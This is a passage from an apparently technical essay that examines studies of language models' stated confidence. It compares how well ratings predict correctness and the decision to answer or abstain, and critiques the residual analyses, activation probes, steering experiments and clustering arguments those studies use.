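| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

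Across both datasets, numerical ratings had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability. On SimpleQA, all four models' ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness. On MMLU-Pro, the same was true of GPT-4o and Qwen 3, while the two Gemma models' ratings predicted neither.

The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models, which rated their confidence in phrases. Their ratings predicted the decision better than token probability did in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median difference of 0.16. Stated confidence also predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two, so token probability was not clearly the better guide to correctness for these models. Kim and Kang's warning applies here too, since which measure was better changed with the context in 8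 of their 20 settings.

Even a model that knows its chances perfectly can show a difference between the two AUROCs. Suppose half its answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 50% chance, and it stands by only the first half. Its confidence then predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and half of the 50% answers are right. The difference of 0.26 is larger than most of the models showed.

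### What is left after removing token probability

Kumaran recognizes this problem and compares two accounts. In the first, the rating is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold. In the second, the rating also reflects a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness.

To decide between them, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts each rating from the token probability and kept the remainder:

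remainder = rating − (a + b × token probability).

Token probability serves as a proxy for the evidence that the answer is right. Kumaran argues that if the rating contains only that evidence and noise, the part of it that token probability doesn't explain should predict neither correctness nor the decision. If the rating contains a readiness to commit, that part should still predict the decision.

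With phrases, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness. The numerical ratings on SimpleQA gave similar results for three models. For Qwen 3, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.85 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness. For Gemma 4, the values were 0.51 and 0.36. In several cases the AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so answers with a higher remainder were less likely to be right. Kumaran takes this as strong evidence against the first account.

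Clustering can produce this reversal by itself. Suppose two answers are both rated 100, but the first has a higher token probability. The line predicts a higher rating for the first, so its remainder is smaller. Among tied ratings, the remainder therefore ranks answers in the reverse order of token probability. This happened with Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where the model reported 100 almost every time. Token probability had an AUROC of about 0.79 for correctness and 0.82 for the decision, and the remainder had 0.215 and 0.177, almost exactly 1 minus those values. Kumaran treats this case as unusable, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree wherever many ratings are tied.

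The evidence on the decision is stronger, because this effect lowers the remainder's AUROC for both outcomes, and Qwen 3's was still 0.85. In a separate regression, which doesn't have this problem with ties, the ratings also added little information about correctness. Their unique share of the explained variation was typically about 2%.

The first account is also compatible with more results than Kumaran's argument suggests. If the model abstains whenever its rating is low, any noise in the rating also affects the decision. For example, a model might give 100 answers, each with a token probability of 0.6, of which 60 are right. It overestimates its chances on 50 of them, rates them 90 and stands by them. It underestimates its chances on the other 50, rates them 30 and abstains. If each group contains 30 right answers, the remainder predicts the decision perfectly but doesn't predict correctness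 at all, even though every rating was an estimate of correctness, although a bad one.

So the residual analysis shows that the ratings and the decisions share something unrelated to correctness, but not whether this is a readiness to commit or a persistent mistake about the chance of being right. One way to find out would be to tell the model, before it rates its confidence, how serious the consequences of a wrong answer will be. A readiness to commit should fall as the consequences get worse, but an estimate of correctness should stay the same.

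### Are stated confidence and accuracy separate inside the model?

Kumaran also tested whether Gemma 4's activations just after its answer predicted whether it would later choose to answer or abstain. The model had not yet been shown that choice. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had an answer, the decision probe reached 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53.

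The model's state after the answer also somewhat influences what it does. Kumaran took the direction in the activations that separates high from low phrase ratings and removed the part it shares with token probability. Pushing the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Pushing it the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only 15% of questions.

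Miao and Ungar are more optimistic, arguing that Qwen2.5-7B has the information it needs to judge its accuracy but fails to use it when it states a number. They sampled the model's answers 50 times per question and trained a probe to predict how often it was right. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, although the prompt had not asked about confidence.

However, a probe is trained on whether the model's answers were correct, so it could learn which kinds of question are hard and predict accuracy from that, even if the model never uses this information to judge its answers. Miao and Ungar also built a system that steers the model's stated confidence to match the probe's estimate, so the assessment comes from the probe rather than the model. They report that calibration improved four- to sevenfold.

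Their main evidence that accuracy and stated confidence are separate is that the two probes point in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine below 0.04 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). Kumaran similarly found a cosine of −0.01 between the probes for correctness and the decision.

These figures are less informative than they look. In a space of 3,600 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so noisy probes will look perpendicular whatever they measure. Perpendicular probes can also give correlated outputs if the activations they read are correlated. Correlating the two probes' outputs over many questions would be a direct check.

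Directions based on differences between group averages, as in steering, overlap more. When Miao and Ungar asked a model to rate its confidence without answering, its directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for both an answer and a rating, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the cause must be the request for both. Kumaran's directions for stated confidence and token probability had cosines of 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in Gemma 3. The internal signals are therefore probably distinct but related, and how much they overlap depends on the model, the prompt and the method.

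### Does clustering rule out a self-assessment?

Dai and Wang suggest that reports cluster on 90, 95 and 100 because of token frequencies in training rather than deliberate self-assessment. As an argument that no self-assessment lies behind the numbers, this would run as follows:

1. Models report their confidence with a few round numbers.
2. A model with a real estimate of its chance of being right would report it at full resolution.
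3. Therefore, the models have no such estimate.

The second premise usually goes unstated, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. People who round their probabilities are one counterexample, but the way models choose tokens also gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose a model has an internal confidence signal s, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and that the raw scores of three numbers depend on it like this:

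- 90 has a score of 1.
- 95 has a score of 0.2 + 2s.
- 100 has a score of −3 + 6s.

At temperature 0, the model prints the number with the highest score. That is 90 when s is below 0.4, 95 when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 100 above that. The signal is continuous, but only three numbers appear. The score of a number such as 93 could also rise with s without ever being the highest.

In this example, both number preference and self-assessment affect the scores. The fixed part of each score reflects how much the model favours that number in general, and the part that depends on s reflects the model's confidence in its answer. We can infer from clustering that the fixed parts matter, but not that the other parts are zero.

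In some of the experiments, a model's reports hide a difference that it can express in another way. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4's numerical ratings predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while its phrase ratings reached 0.64 and its token probabilities 0.80. The comparison is imperfect, because only 296 of the 500 numerical replies and 391 of the phrase replies were usable, and the model was right more often on those questions than on the full set. Still, Gemma 4's repeated ratings of 100 do not show that it lacked information about which answers were right.

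The reasoning model Magistral Small rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", yet the patching and swap tests in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* still found a confidence signal after the answer. When an answer with a low rating received activations from one with a high rating, its rating rose. The researchers deliberately chose answers from the two ends of the scale, so the test doesn't show whether the signal also varied among the many answers with the top rating. In other models, methods that recover a modest amount of extra information from answers with the same rating suggest that the signal sometimes varies among them.

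The internal signal could also be coarse. In Gemma 4, the activations along the direction that predicts the later decision formed two separate groups, the smaller containing 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. If the model's state after an answer is roughly "keep" or "withhold", a report that uses only two or three numbers might reflect it quite accurately. But a probe trained to separate two groups tends to make them look further apart, and Kumaran does not say that these measurements came from answers the probe had not seen in training.

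### A real signal can be a poor guide

Rejecting the argument from clustering doesn't make the numbers trustworthy. The steering and swap tests show that an internal state affects the rating, but not that the state is about the chance of being right, or that it is accurate. Kumaran makes a similar distinction and does not claim that the ratings are "not confidence", since a subjective, badly calibrated estimate is still an estimate.

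The translation into a rating is also unreliable. The clearest sign is that different ratings of the same answers agree so little. Kumaran had four models rate each answer once with a phrase and once with a number. The rank correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 on SimpleQA, and from 0.03 for Gemma 3 to 0.46 for Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro. Ties lower these correlations, especially for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, but if both ratings accurately reflected one estimate, they should agree much better.

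A model can rate the same answer differently even when it chooses from the same ten phrases. In the DeepMind team's trivia experiment, Gemma 3 rated each answer in two runs, with the instructions before the question in one and after the answer in the other. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so each accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

It is also unclear how much of the assessment is about the model itself. Both studies supplied the answer as text and told the model that it had written it. The model could judge that answer as it would anyone else's, by how well it fits the question. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence depends on how a supplied answer is written. Apparent authorship also matters, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found lower confidence in answers that appeared in the user's message. To test whether the stored signal depends on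 authorship, researchers could present another model's answers to a model as its own and check whether the activations at the line break predict its ratings equally well.

Similar doubts apply to ratings of other internal states. Kumaran warns that a self-report may not track what it appears to be about, citing confidence ratings that were given in answer to a question about correctness but mostly predicted commitment. If a model rated its interest in a task at 80 out of 100, a researcher would likewise need to find an internal state that changes the rating, then check whether that state also predicts behaviour that shows interest, such as choosing the task over others. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* leaves open whether even the confidence mechanism counts as introspection in a strong sense.

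The line-break result suggests a test of scale-following in which the prompt names the range only after the answer. Later text can't affect earlier activations, so the signal stored at the line break would be identical for [0, 100] and [60, 100]. Any difference in the normalized reports must come from how the model reads the signal or turns it into a number. Researchers could also swap line-break activations between answers on the unusual range. If the reports moved up and down with the swapped signal but stayed on the model's preferred numbers, the model would have an internal assessment but still not be following the scale.
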